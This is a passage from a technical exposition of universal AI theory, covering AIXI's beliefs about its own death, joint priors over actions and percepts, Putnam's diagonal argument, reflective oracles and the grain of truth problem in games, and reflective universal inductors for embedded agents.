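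So the specialists seem right that a well-trained AIXI need not drop the anvil. But it must still extrapolate from harmless interference to a fatal blow, and no theorem covers that step. When a danger is unlike anything the robot has survived, its expectations depend on which continuation is shorter to describe.

### Missing probability as death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give the dispute a mathematical form. They interpret the shortfall in a semimeasure's probabilities as the chance that the agent dies. If $h$ is the history so far and $a$ is the action just taken, the probability of death in environment $\nu$ is

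$$L_\nu(ha)=1-\sum_e \nu(e\mid ha)$$

An agent is a rule for responding to percepts, so if no percept comes, it never acts again.

They then show that this is equivalent to a more familiar way of modelling death, which adds a special percept to the environment. The percept has a reward of zero and a probability equal to the shortfall, and it repeats forever once it has appeared. The probabilities now sum to one, and every policy keeps its value because the added terms are all multiplied by zero. An agent with a semimeasure for a model therefore behaves as if death were worth exactly zero, though nobody specified that value.

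This makes the choice of reward scale matter. Normally, subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change which policy is best. But suppose a safe action earns 0.6 at every step and another action kills the agent. With rewards between 0 and 1, the safe action is better. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes the safe action earn −0.4 at every step while death is still worth 0, so death is better. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and seeks it if they are always negative. They tentatively suggest using this to make an agent that would destroy itself if it became too capable, but concede that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous.

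AIXI doesn't know its environment and has to estimate the risk. Take a risky environment $\mu$ and a safe version of it, $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, which rescales $\mu$'s probabilities at each step so that they sum to one. Whatever percept arrives, the safe version gave it a probability $1/(1-L_\mu)$ times as high. Surviving one step therefore changes the odds between them as follows:

$$\frac{w_\mu(hae)}{w_{\mu_{\text{norm}}}(hae)}=\bigl(1-L_\mu(ha)\bigr)\,\frac{w_\mu(h)}{w_{\mu_{\text{norm}}}(h)}$$

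The factor is never above one. If the two start with equal weight and $\mu$ gives a 10 per cent chance of death at each step, then after 50 steps the safe version is favoured by nearly 200 to 1. Only the agent's death could count in favour of $\mu$, and a dead agent doesn't update. Watching anvils crush other robots doesn't favour $\mu$ either, because the safe version predicts those observations just as well. This is a precise form of Bensinger's point about the identical robot.

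Martin and colleagues also prove that if the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step tends to zero along the path it follows, whatever the real risk. An agent that faced a constant 10 per cent risk would almost certainly die long before any limit mattered, so the gradual shift in the odds is more informative. The prior can delay this shift. If describing the rescaling took 30 extra bits, the risky version would start with a billion times more weight, and the agent would have to survive about 200 steps to cancel that advantage.

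AIXI becomes sure that it is immortal only by taking risks and surviving them. In another of their examples, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. An agent that always takes the safe action is never at risk, so the odds it assigns to the jump being risky rather than safe never change. If its prior made the cliff look deadly, it goes on believing that. Under these theorems, a cautious robot can keep a correct belief about the anvil, but the belief has to come from the prior and from whatever the robot has learned about physics. One specialist puts AIXI's initial probability of dying at step $t$ at about $2^{-K(t)}$ and suspects that suitable experience could bring that probability close to one, though he gives no proof.

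### A prior over actions as well as percepts

Ordinary AIXI cannot learn anything from its own behaviour, because its hypotheses never predict its actions. Wyeth and Hutter study an agent they call joint AIXI, which they consider the most direct way to change this. It treats its history as a single sequence, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, and applies the Solomonoff prior $\xi_U$ to all of it. A hypothesis $\nu_i$ then describes a universe that produces both the agent's actions and its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter found no detailed analysis of such an agent, though many people had assumed it would fail.

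To choose an action, the agent needs the probability of each percept that might follow. By the definition of conditional probability,

$$\xi_U(e\mid ha)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(hae)}{\xi_U(ha)}=\sum_i w_i(ha)\,\nu_i(e\mid ha),\qquad w_i(ha)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\xi_U(ha)}$$

The weight after the action can be written in terms of the weight before it:

$$w_i(ha)=w_i(h)\,\frac{\nu_i(a\mid h)}{\xi_U(a\mid h)}$$

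A hypothesis gains weight if it gave the action a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one. Ordinary AIXI does not update on its own actions, so its weights change only when a percept arrives.

Suppose joint AIXI gives equal weight to two hypotheses, and under both of them pressing a button has no effect. In a high-reward universe, the agent presses the button with probability 0.9 and gets a reward with probability 0.8 whether it presses or not. In a low-reward universe, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2. Ordinary AIXI would expect a reward with probability 0.5 either way and be indifferent. For joint AIXI, pressing raises the weight of the high-reward universe to 0.9, so the probability of a reward is $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$. If it doesn't press, the probability is 0.26. It therefore presses the button, even though it is certain that the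 button has no effect.

This is evidential reasoning, which judges an action by both what it causes and what it indicates about the world. It also lets an agent treat its choice as evidence about the choices of similar agents. Joint AIXI reasons this way one action at a time. Wyeth and Hutter call the rule somewhat short-sighted because the agent plans ahead but doesn't treat its intended later actions as evidence now.

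The effect depends on hypotheses that link the agent to its environment. Each hypothesis could instead pair a policy $\pi$ with an environment $\nu$, with the prior treating the two as independent and giving the pair weight $2^{-K(\pi)}2^{-K(\nu)}$. The sum over policies would then separate from the sum over environments and cancel when one conditions on the actions, leaving AIXI's ordinary mixture up to a constant factor. In the button example, independence would add a generous universe whose agent rarely presses and a mean one whose agent usually does, so pressing would no longer be evidence of which kind of universe the agent is in. Self-AIXI, an earlier agent that is uncertain about its own policy, makes this independence assumption.

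A joint hypothesis can also describe damage to the agent's own decisions, such as a magnet near the processor that makes every action a 0. No hypothesis of ordinary AIXI can describe this. But joint AIXI makes little use of such descriptions when it plans. It applies AIXI's planning formula to the new probabilities, so it still assumes that it will pick the best available action at every later step. A hypothesis that an anvil would leave it unable to choose affects its weights, but not this assumption.

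### Failing to learn that an environment copies

Wyeth and Hutter test the joint prior on a very simple environment. Every action is a bit, and the percept is a reward equal to that bit. They show that for some infinite sequence of actions, the prior never fully learns this. Its probability for the correct percept falls below a fixed number less than one infinitely often. The product of its probabilities for all the correct percepts therefore shrinks to zero:

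$$\xi^U(a_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})\to0$$

Here $\xi^U$ is the environment obtained from $\xi_U$ by predicting each percept after the action is taken. For ordinary AIXI, the same product stays above a fixed positive number whatever the actions, because copying is one of its hypotheses. The joint prior therefore lacks the dominance that guarantees learning for AIXI's mixture.

This easy rule can be hard to learn because "the percept copies the action" isn't a complete hypothesis in the joint prior. It doesn't say what the actions will be. If the actions follow a computable pattern, some program generates both the pattern and the copies, and Solomonoff's convergence theorem applies to the whole history. The sequence on which learning fails must therefore be incomputable. Its existence follows from work by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) on whether the Solomonoff prior can predict selected bits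 of a sequence when an adversary chooses the others.

The same work leads to a proof that the joint prior learns every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, provided the prior is rescaled at every step so that its probabilities sum to one. The probability it assigns to the correct percept tends to one, even if an adversary chooses the actions. The proof requires only that some program can always compute the next percept from the history and the latest action.

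Together, the two theorems show that the problem without rescaling is missing probability. In the copying environment, the rescaled probability of the correct bit tends to one, so the probability of the wrong bit must become negligible and cannot explain the shortfall. If we read the missing probability as death, the agent has no serious doubt that a percept would copy its action, but it keeps assigning a substantial probability to that action having been its last. Rescaling fixes this by removing death from the prior, so an agent with the rescaled prior could represent its destruction only as an endless run of some dismal percept.

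The positive result also gives no bound on how long learning takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to environments that involve chance, though they leave the question open. The result covers only the percepts that follow the actions the agent takes, but whether a choice is good depends on what the alternatives would have led to.

The negative result is even less conclusive about joint AIXI itself, which chooses its own actions and may never produce the troublesome sequence. In the copying environment, the best policy is to choose 1 every time. A history of all 1s is computable, so an agent that followed this policy would learn to predict its rewards. Nobody has shown that joint AIXI would follow this policy. Wyeth and Hutter assume worst-case actions because the agent choosing them lies outside its own class of hypotheses, so the convergence theorem doesn't apply to its history. They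 leave open whether joint AIXI behaves well in reasonable environments.

Other recent work also uses joint models, but builds them differently. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* predicts actions and percepts with a single mixture, and uses reflective oracles to enlarge the hypothesis class so that the agent, unlike joint AIXI, can belong to it. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, compares another proposal with joint AIXI. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) defines the smallest model that predicts an agent and its environment together, treating two histories as the same state if they lead to the same predictions about future actions and observations. That definition takes the true joint process as given, but an agent with a simplicity prior would still have to discover it.

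## Can the prior include the computation that uses it?

The convergence theorem guarantees learning only if the true environment has positive weight in the prior. If the environment contains the predictor, the prior must therefore include a hypothesis about a world in which the predictor runs. The philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic explains why the Solomonoff prior has no such hypothesis. Putnam took Carnap's logic to be a search for a universal formal method of learning from experience. As Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument, such a method would have to be computable and eventually detect every computable pattern, and no method can do both.

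### A sequence that defeats its predictor

Take any computable predictor $p$, and let $p(1\mid x)$ be the probability it gives to a 1 after the string $x$. Now define a sequence bit by bit:

$$x_{t+1}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } p(1\mid x_{1:t})\ge 1/2\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A program can run $p$ at every step and print the opposite of what $p$ favours, so the sequence is computable. Yet $p$ never gives the next bit a probability above 1/2. After $n$ bits it has given the sequence a probability of at most $2^{-n}$, whereas a predictor that ran the sequence's own program would have given it probability one. (If we can compute $p$'s probabilities only approximately, we can choose a bit whose probability is certainly below 0.6, and the argument still works.)

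For example, Laplace's rule of succession says that after $k$ ones in $n$ bits, the probability of another 1 is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. It starts at 1/2, so the first bit of the opposing sequence is 0. The rule then gives 1/3, so the next bit is 1, which brings it back to 1/2. Continuing in this way produces 010101..., a simple pattern that Laplace's rule never learns. A better predictor would learn this pattern after a few bits, but it has its own opposing sequence. The program for that sequence is only slightly longer than the program for the predictor, so a simple predictor has a simple opposing sequence.

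A predictor that learns every computable sequence cannot be computable. One of the models Solomonoff proposed in 1964 was a mixture of all computable probability measures. By the convergence theorem, this mixture learns every computable sequence, so no program can compute it, as Solomonoff noted. A universe in which someone ran the mixture would not be computable either, so it would not be among the mixture's hypotheses.

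### Why a larger class does not help

The prior $M$ is one of the lower semicomputable semimeasures that it averages, so it seems to avoid this problem. A program can approximate $M(x)$ with estimates that never decrease. But a prediction is a ratio, $M(xb)/M(x)$, and when the estimates of the numerator and denominator both rise, the estimate of the ratio can rise or fall.

Sterkenburg gives a short proof that $M$'s predictions are not lower semicomputable. If they were, a program could try longer and longer runs of ones until it found a run after which the estimated probability of another 1 exceeded 1/2. It would eventually find one, because $M$ learns the sequence of all ones. The program would print that run and then a 0, and repeat the process from there. The resulting sequence would be computable, but $M$ would assign a probability of more than 1/2 to a 1 just before each of its infinitely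 many zeros. That contradicts $M$'s ability to learn every computable sequence.

$M$'s predictions are only limit-computable. A program can produce estimates that converge to the right value, but they may move up or down, and nobody can tell how close they are. Sterkenburg points out that anyone who used $M$ would have to stop at some estimate. If a computable rule decided when to stop, the result would be a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument would apply to it.

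Now imagine a world that always outputs the bit to which $M$ gives the lower probability. $M$ gives its first $n$ bits a probability of at most $2^{-n}$, and dominance then limits every hypothesis $\nu$ in the class:

$$\nu(x_{1:n})\le 2^{K(\nu)}M(x_{1:n})\le 2^{K(\nu)-n}$$

A fair coin gives the same bits a probability of $2^{-n}$, so no hypothesis can give them a probability more than a constant factor higher. The world follows a strict rule, but under the Solomonoff prior it is effectively indistinguishable from noise.

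We could enlarge the class again by giving every program a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program halts. However, the best predictor for the new class would not be computable even with that device. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that the same problem arises with any deterministic oracle. A stronger oracle makes the old predictor computable, but it also enlarges the class of worlds, and the best predictor for the larger class is not computable with that oracle.

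### Where AIXI stands

AIXI has to choose actions as well as make predictions, so the gap in computability between it and its hypotheses is wider than for a system that only predicts. The table combines Sterkenburg's results with those that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports for AIXI with an infinite horizon.

| Object | What a program can do |
|---|---|
| Probabilities in an environment of AIXI's class | Approximate them by estimates that only rise |
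| Solomonoff's next-bit predictions | Approximate them in the limit, without knowing the error |
| Actions within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best | Approximate them in the limit, without knowing the error |
| AIXI's exact best action | Not even approximate it in the limit |

Finding the exact best action is harder because two actions can be equally good. The estimates of their values may then converge while the action with the higher estimate keeps changing.

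Therefore, no environment in AIXI's class can contain AIXI. If two AIXI agents share a world, each is part of the other's environment, so each gives its true environment zero weight. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) notes that this is typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment. Two agents that are part of each other's environments cannot both meet that requirement.

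### The same problem in game theory

Game theorists met this difficulty when they asked how rational players could learn to predict one another. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever. Each player has beliefs about the others' strategies, updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule, and plays a best reply. If each player's beliefs give positive probability to the others' actual strategies, play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. Kalai and Lehrer called this condition on beliefs a grain of truth.

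The condition is hard to meet because the other players are also computing best replies to their beliefs. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) defines it for a whole class of strategies. A player's beliefs must not rule out anything that can happen when the others use any strategies from the class, and the class must contain a best reply to those beliefs. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class with this property.

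Small classes of strategies that contain their own best replies are easy to find. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the game repeats, and each strategy in the class cooperates until some fixed step (or forever) but defects permanently once the opponent defects. The best reply is also in the class: cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, then defect for good. But Leike and colleagues note that adding tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, breaks this property, because the best reply may then be outside the class.

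Larger classes have the problems we have already seen. A best reply to beliefs about all computable strategies may not be computable, and a class of all strategies has too many members to give each one positive weight. John Nachbar proved that for many repeated games no class can meet all four of these conditions. Players must learn to predict each other, and each must always have a nearly best reply in the class. The class must also stay the same under simple changes such as renaming the actions. Finally, for every randomised strategy, the class must contain a deterministic one that takes only actions the randomised strategy chooses with at least some fixed probability. Wyeth and colleagues call this condition purity.

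The regress is easiest to see in matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If both are deterministic programs that know each other's code and predict each other correctly, then whichever player loses should have shown the other side. If each tries to predict the other by running its program, neither program ever finishes. A halting oracle does not help, because it works for ordinary programs but not for programs that use the oracle.

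### An oracle that can answer questions about its users

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, proposed a device that answers questions about programs that may themselves use the device. A query consists of a program $T$ that can flip coins and call the oracle, and a rational number $p$ between 0 and 1. In later versions it also includes a history $x$ for the program to read. Roughly, the query asks whether $T$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. If $T$ is certain to halt with a 0 or a 1, there are three cases:

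- If the probability is greater than $p$, the oracle answers 1.
- If the probability is less than $p$, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may give either answer and may choose between them at random.

One program can find another's output probability by checking whether it is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the result, and so on. Ten checks narrow it to an interval about a thousandth wide. Since this doesn't require running the other program, two programs can predict each other without entering an infinite loop.

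Random answers make this possible. A standard technique lets a program obtain its own code, so a program $L$ can ask the oracle whether $L$ itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and then do the opposite. A deterministic oracle would always be wrong about $L$. If the oracle instead answers 1 with probability $r$, then $L$ outputs 1 with probability $1-r$. If $r$ is greater than 1/2, then $1-r$ is less than 1/2, so the oracle must always answer 0 and $r$ is 0, a contradiction. If $r$ is less than 1/2, the oracle must always answer 1 and $r$ is 1, again a contradiction. So $r$ must be exactly 1/2.

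That leaves $r=1/2$. Then $L$ outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the oracle may answer at random. $L$ does the opposite of every answer, but no answer is false about the probability that $L$ outputs 1. If $L$ asked about a threshold of 0.7 instead, the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 0.3, and $L$ would output 1 with probability 0.7.

Even a cleverer program cannot work out $r$ and then do the opposite with certainty, because it receives only individual answers drawn with that probability. It can estimate $r$ from repeated queries, but the estimate is random. Small changes in $r$ therefore make only small changes in the probability of each output, so the program cannot jump from one output to the other exactly at the threshold.

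### Why such an oracle exists

It is easy to make the oracle right about a single program, but it has to be right about infinitely many programs that query it about one another. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point argument to prove that this is possible. They consider infinite tables with one entry for each query, giving the probability that the oracle answers 1, and one for each program, giving the probability that the program outputs 1. They then specify which tables may follow a given table.

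In the new table, the entry for a query must be 1 if the program's old entry is above $p$, 0 if it is below $p$, and anything from 0 to 1 if it equals $p$. If a program's first step is to halt, its new entry is its output. If its first step is to flip a coin or call the oracle, its new entry is the average of the old entries for the two ways it could continue, weighted by the probabilities of the two outcomes. A table describes a reflective oracle if these rules allow the new table to be identical to the old one.

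For the program $L$, we can graph the new value of $r$ against the old one. If the old value is below 1/2, the new value is 1, and if the old value is above 1/2, the new value is 0. At exactly 1/2, any new value is allowed, so a vertical line joins the two halves of the graph. The diagonal on which the new value equals the old one crosses this vertical line at 1/2. If the oracle could not answer at random, the vertical line would be missing and the graph would never meet the diagonal.

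The infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees such a crossing for the whole table. It requires that the possible tables form a compact, convex set, that the tables allowed to follow any given one form a non-empty convex set, and that the rule still holds in the limit. All three conditions hold because every entry lies between 0 and 1 and the oracle may give any mixture of answers at a threshold.

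The argument also covers programs that may never halt. Let $\lambda_T(1\mid x)$ and $\lambda_T(0\mid x)$ be the probabilities that $T$ halts with each output. They may sum to less than one. The oracle then acts as if $T$ output 1 with some probability $q$, where

$$\lambda_T(1\mid x)\le q\le 1-\lambda_T(0\mid x)$$

The oracle thus divides the missing probability between the outputs 0 and 1. If $T$ loops forever, the table entry only has to stay the same from one step to the next, so $q$ could be any number.

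### A Solomonoff prior that contains its predictor

Given a fixed reflective oracle $O$, every program with access to $O$ defines a complete probability measure, with $q$ as the probability that the next bit is 1. These measures make up the reflective class, which includes all computable probability measures. A program can list this class by listing all programs that call the oracle, whereas no program can list all the computable measures and nothing else.

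As with the ordinary Solomonoff prior, we can give each measure $\nu$ a weight $w_\nu=2^{-K(\nu)}$. We still have to show that some predictor inside the class dominates the whole class. Kusum uses a construction by Wyeth and colleagues in which a program $Q$ looks up its own earlier predictions. Let $\xi^O(x)$ be the probability that $Q$, once the oracle has filled in any missing probability, gives to the history $x$. After $x$, the program outputs the bit $b$ with probability

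$$\lambda_Q(b\mid x)=\frac{\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(xb)}{\xi^O(x)}$$

The denominator involves only predictions that $Q$ has already made, and $Q$ gets them from the oracle without running itself, so the definition is not circular. Filling in missing probability can only raise the chance of each bit, so $\xi^O(b\mid x)\ge\lambda_Q(b\mid x)$. Multiplying both sides by $\xi^O(x)$ gives

$$\xi^O(xb)\ge\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(xb)$$

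The convergence theorem needs this dominance, and this time the predictor belongs to the class it dominates. Kusum also proves that the class contains every hypothesis computable from the predictor's forecasts. What happens in a world can therefore depend on the forecasts, and the predictor will still learn to predict it.

We can test this on a world that queries the oracle on whether $\xi^O$ gives the next bit more than a 1/2 chance of being 1, and then outputs the opposite. If the forecast is above 1/2, the true probability of a 1 is zero, and if it is below 1/2, the true probability is one, so the error is more than 1/2 in both cases. By the convergence theorem, the squared errors have a finite sum with probability one, so this can happen only finitely many times. From some point on, the forecast must be exactly 1/2, and the world's outputs must approach fair coin flips. The forecast of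 1/2 is therefore correct here, whereas Solomonoff's $M$ could do no better than a coin on its own opposing world because that world was outside its class.

Membership in the class also settles a question about the environment that copies the agent's action, which the joint Solomonoff prior may fail to learn. Kusum considers sequences in which every even bit repeats the bit before it, while an adversary may choose the odd bits. Let $\nu$ be a hypothesis that uses the copying rule for even bits and $\xi^O$'s own forecasts for odd bits. It is in the class because one can compute it from those forecasts. When we compare $\nu$ with $\xi^O$, the odd bits cancel, and dominance gives

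$$\prod_{t\ \text{even}}\xi^O(x_t\mid x_{<t})\ge 2^{-c}$$

for a constant $c$ that depends on the length of the copying rule. The forecasts of the copied bits must therefore approach certainty, with a bound on the total error that rescaling the ordinary prior did not provide. Kusum proves a corresponding result for rules that involve chance. If a rule limits the probability of the next bit to an interval, the forecasts approach that interval with probability one.

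### Agents that can model their equals

In 2015 Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used a reflective oracle to build a version of AIXI that, according to Wyeth and Hutter, is at the same level of computability as its hypotheses. Choosing the best action requires one more use of the oracle. Suppose the agent has two actions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, whose expected values $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$ lie between 0 and 1. It describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

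$$\frac{V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1}{2}$$

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than 1/2. The agent takes $\alpha$ if the answer is 1 and $\beta$ if it is 0. The answer is always 1 if $\alpha$ is better and always 0 if $\beta$ is better. If they are equally good, it doesn't matter which action the agent takes. The agent thus avoids the ties that made AIXI's exact action so hard to compute.

Leike and colleagues show that for every environment in the reflective class, some best policy of this kind is computable with the oracle. An environment that contains several such agents is therefore also in the class. This solves the grain of truth problem for a class that contains every computable strategy. The result is consistent with Nachbar's theorem because the class violates purity. For example, the class includes a strategy that at step $t$ uses the oracle to determine what the $t$-th program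 on a list would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so each one at some step takes an action that this strategy never takes at that step.

Convergence to equilibrium also depends on how much the players know. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the 2016 paper did not correctly state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the game is known and all players are Bayesian. They supply one by constructing a single strategy that dominates the reflective class and that each player can use as a belief about every opponent. If players care almost only about the next round of matching pennies, they come to play heads and tails about equally often. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers when the two actions are equally good, so the players do not have to be told to randomise. The 2025 paper also extends reflective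 oracles from two symbols to any finite number, so that players can have different sets of actions.

If the players do not know the game, a grain of truth is not enough for them to learn to play well. Leike and colleagues imagine a game of matching pennies in which one player repeats heads, heads, tails and the other always shows heads. The first wins two rounds in three, so the second could do better. But if each player's prior gives a very high probability to earning nothing ever again after any departure from its routine, neither will take the risk. They will then never discover their mistake, even though both priors include the truth. Thompson sampling avoids this problem. A player using it picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. In any computable game, such players come arbitrarily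 close to best replies with probability approaching one.

### How hard is it to compute a reflective oracle?

The fixed-point proof does not give a way to find a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues describe a program that approximates one in the limit. The program lists all queries, and at stage $k$ it assigns each of the first $k$ an approximate answer probability that is a multiple of $2^{-k}$. It then runs the programs in these queries for $k$ steps and checks whether their outputs contradict the assigned answers. If they don't, it goes on to stage $k+1$ with one more query and finer probabilities. If every extension of the current assignment fails the check, it goes back and tries another assignment. Because each stage has only finitely many assignments and a reflective oracle exists, the program revises each stage only finitely often. The assignments therefore converge to a reflective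 oracle, though no one can tell when a given answer has settled.

This result is surprising. The oracle's random answers prevent anyone from using it to solve the halting problem, even though it seems to reveal what any program will output. Wyeth and Hutter count the result as a strong point in favour of reflective AIXI, because a program can approximate reflective AIXI's choices in the limit, and nobody has shown this for exact AIXI.

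Putnam's argument still works with a machine outside the class. For an oracle $O$ of this kind, a machine with a halting oracle could compute the forecasts of $\xi^O$ to any accuracy and always output the less likely bit. The predictor would never learn this sequence, so the sequence is not in the reflective class. That class is therefore not universal, even though reflective oracles let a predictor belong to its own class of worlds.

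### What the oracle costs

Every program can call the oracle, and the length of a hypothesis does not include a description of the oracle. A universe could run the ideal agent only if its physics supplied an oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues make this assumption explicit by supposing that a program with access to the agent's oracle can compute the laws of physics. If our universe is computable, it contains at most approximations to the agent, and the convergence theorem does not cover these. Wyeth and Hutter regard unbounded computation as the model's one serious limitation, and other researchers have therefore studied inductors with limited computing time.

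There are also many reflective oracles, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game with finitely many players and actions, some reflective oracle makes the players follow it, so choosing an oracle in effect means choosing an equilibrium. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each has to choose a side. With one oracle they both keep left, with another they both keep right, and with a third each chooses at random and they sometimes crash.

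The players must also share the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people in general, though they suggest that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to accept for one agent that uses an oracle to model both itself and its environment. The environment need not use the oracle, because the class already includes every computable environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proposes a variant of reflective oracles called the reflective universal inductor.

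Finally, the reflective oracle's outputs for programs that never halt are largely arbitrary. A program may reproduce all the agent's observations and then loop forever without printing another bit. In the Solomonoff prior, this program's weight goes to neither possible next bit, so their probabilities sum to less than one, and the agent can treat the shortfall as its chance of death. With a reflective oracle, that weight is divided between the possible next bits, which leaves no shortfall to interpret this way.

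This freedom is hard to remove, because the theory depends on it. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved that if the payoffs of a game such as matching pennies are changed by small random amounts, rational players will almost certainly fail to learn to predict each other. The players randomise only if both actions have exactly the same value, and a random change to the payoffs would normally destroy that equality. Wyeth and colleagues reply that the reflective class is countable, so it does not allow changes by arbitrary real numbers. They add that the oracle's choices about programs that don't halt can shift the players' expectations just enough to make the two values equal. This answers the theorem, but the players' indifference can then depend on those choices.

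## What does an agent believe if its hypotheses include itself?

An agent whose hypotheses cover a whole universe has to predict its own actions as well as its percepts. What it learns about itself can then change its beliefs about the rest of the world, including other agents. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues construct a simplicity prior for such an agent and show that its hypotheses can include the universe it inhabits.

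### One tape for actions and percepts

AIXI models the agent and its environment as two separate programs that exchange actions and percepts. Meulemans and colleagues replace both with one machine that writes the whole history, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, as a string of bits on a single output tape. Each machine $M$ is a hypothesis about the universe. Let $\lambda_M(h)$ be the probability that the output of $M$ begins with the history $h$. Then $\lambda_M(a\mid h)$ describes how the agent behaves, and $\lambda_M(e\mid ha)$ describes how everything else responds.

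The agent's beliefs are a weighted average of these machines:

$$\rho(h)=\sum_M 2^{-K(M)}\,\lambda_M(h)$$

where $K(M)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the machine's code. Joint AIXI also predicts actions and percepts with one mixture and updates on both, but its own behaviour lies outside its class of hypotheses. To avoid this, some machine in the class must be able to reproduce the choices of an agent that consults $\rho$. That machine therefore needs access to $\rho$ too.

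### A forecast that depends on itself

Meulemans and colleagues give every machine an oracle for the mixture $\rho$. Given a history $h$, a bit $b$ and a rational number $p$, the oracle answers whether $\rho(b\mid h)$ is greater than $p$. As with a reflective oracle, the answer may be random only if $\rho(b\mid h)$ equals $p$. A machine can query the oracle repeatedly to find $\rho(b\mid h)$ to any precision, and then plan as the agent would. The mixture $\rho$ with such an oracle is a reflective universal inductor.

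This definition is circular. The forecast averages over what the machines print, which depends on the oracle's answers, and the right answers depend on the forecast. For example, suppose that after some history a contrarian machine has half the total weight. It queries the oracle on whether the next bit is more likely than not to be a 1, and prints the opposite of the answer. The other machines together assign a probability of 0.9 to a 1. If the oracle always answered yes, the contrarian would print 0 and the forecast for a 1 would be 0.45, making the answer wrong. If it always answered no, the contrarian would print 1 and the forecast would be 0.95, so that answer would be wrong too.

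The oracle can avoid the contradiction by answering yes with probability 0.9. The contrarian then prints a 1 with probability 0.1, and the forecast is $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1=0.5$. This equals the query's threshold, where the oracle may answer randomly. If the contrarian had a weight of only 0.1, the forecast would be at least 0.81, and the oracle would always answer yes.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent solution exists for every lower semicomputable prior that gives all the machines positive weight. The reason is the fixed-point argument for reflective oracles, in which the table lists only the oracle's answer probabilities. Running the machines with these probabilities produces the forecast that determines the correct answers. A consistent table exists as long as the forecast changes smoothly when the table does.

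Some machines would make the forecast jump in response to a tiny change in the probability of a query's answer. For example, a machine might repeat a query until the answer is yes and then print a 1. It is certain to print a 1 if yes has any positive probability, but it never prints anything if that probability is zero. Meulemans and colleagues exclude such machines by requiring every machine to set a limit on its queries for each output bit before it makes any of them.

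The solution may not be unique. A universal machine and a preference for short programs would not be enough to determine what the agent should believe if the same prior had several solutions.

### Programs that never halt

When a program stops producing output, a reflective oracle divides its missing probability between 0 and 1. With the new oracle, the program instead adds nothing to the inductor's forecast for either bit.

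Suppose two machines fit the history so far. One has 70 per cent of the weight and prints a 1 next, while the other has 30 per cent and loops forever. The reflective universal inductor assigns probability 0.7 to a 1 and zero to a 0. With a reflective oracle, the probability of a 1 could be anything from 0.7 to 1. The inductor therefore preserves the 0.3 shortfall, which an agent can treat as its chance of death.

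This requires a limit on queries. A reflective oracle needs no limit because its freedom to assign the missing probability lets it accommodate the jumps. Comparing two plans exactly over an infinite future could take infinitely many queries, so no machine in the inductor's class can do it. The class does contain agents that look a finite number of steps ahead and tolerate a small error, such as an agent that looks $t$ steps ahead at time $t$ with an error of at most $1/t$. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the planning depth grows without limit and the error shrinks to zero, such agents come to predict one another correctly and to choose almost optimally by their own beliefs.

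The inductor's oracle also has a single prior built in, so all agents that consult it must start with the same beliefs. Agents with different priors can share a reflective oracle, so Meulemans and colleagues also build a version of their agent with one, which lets it plan over an infinite horizon. In both versions, all the agents must still share one oracle.

### What a copy costs

A prior over whole universes can count code that appears twice only once, which separate priors over policies and environments cannot do. Suppose the agent's policy takes 1,000 bits to specify, and the universe contains a second agent. If the second agent runs the same policy, the universe's program can reuse the code, and the instruction to do so might take 20 bits. A different policy of the same length would take another 1,000 bits. Other things being equal, the universe with the copy has $2^{1000-20}=2^{980}$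 times the prior weight of the universe with the different policy.

This ratio compares the copy with only one alternative, so the agent should not conclude that it almost certainly has a copy. By Kraft's inequality, the total weight of the second agent's possible policies is at most one. If the total is near one, the odds of a copy against all the alternatives together are about $2^{-20}$, or one in a million. That is still far higher than the $2^{-1000}$ that an agent would assign if it treated the two policies as independent, and high enough for ordinary evidence to confirm a copy. If the second agent makes 20 yes-or-no choices exactly as the first agent would, and the alternatives on average gave each of these choices a probability of one half, the odds become about even.

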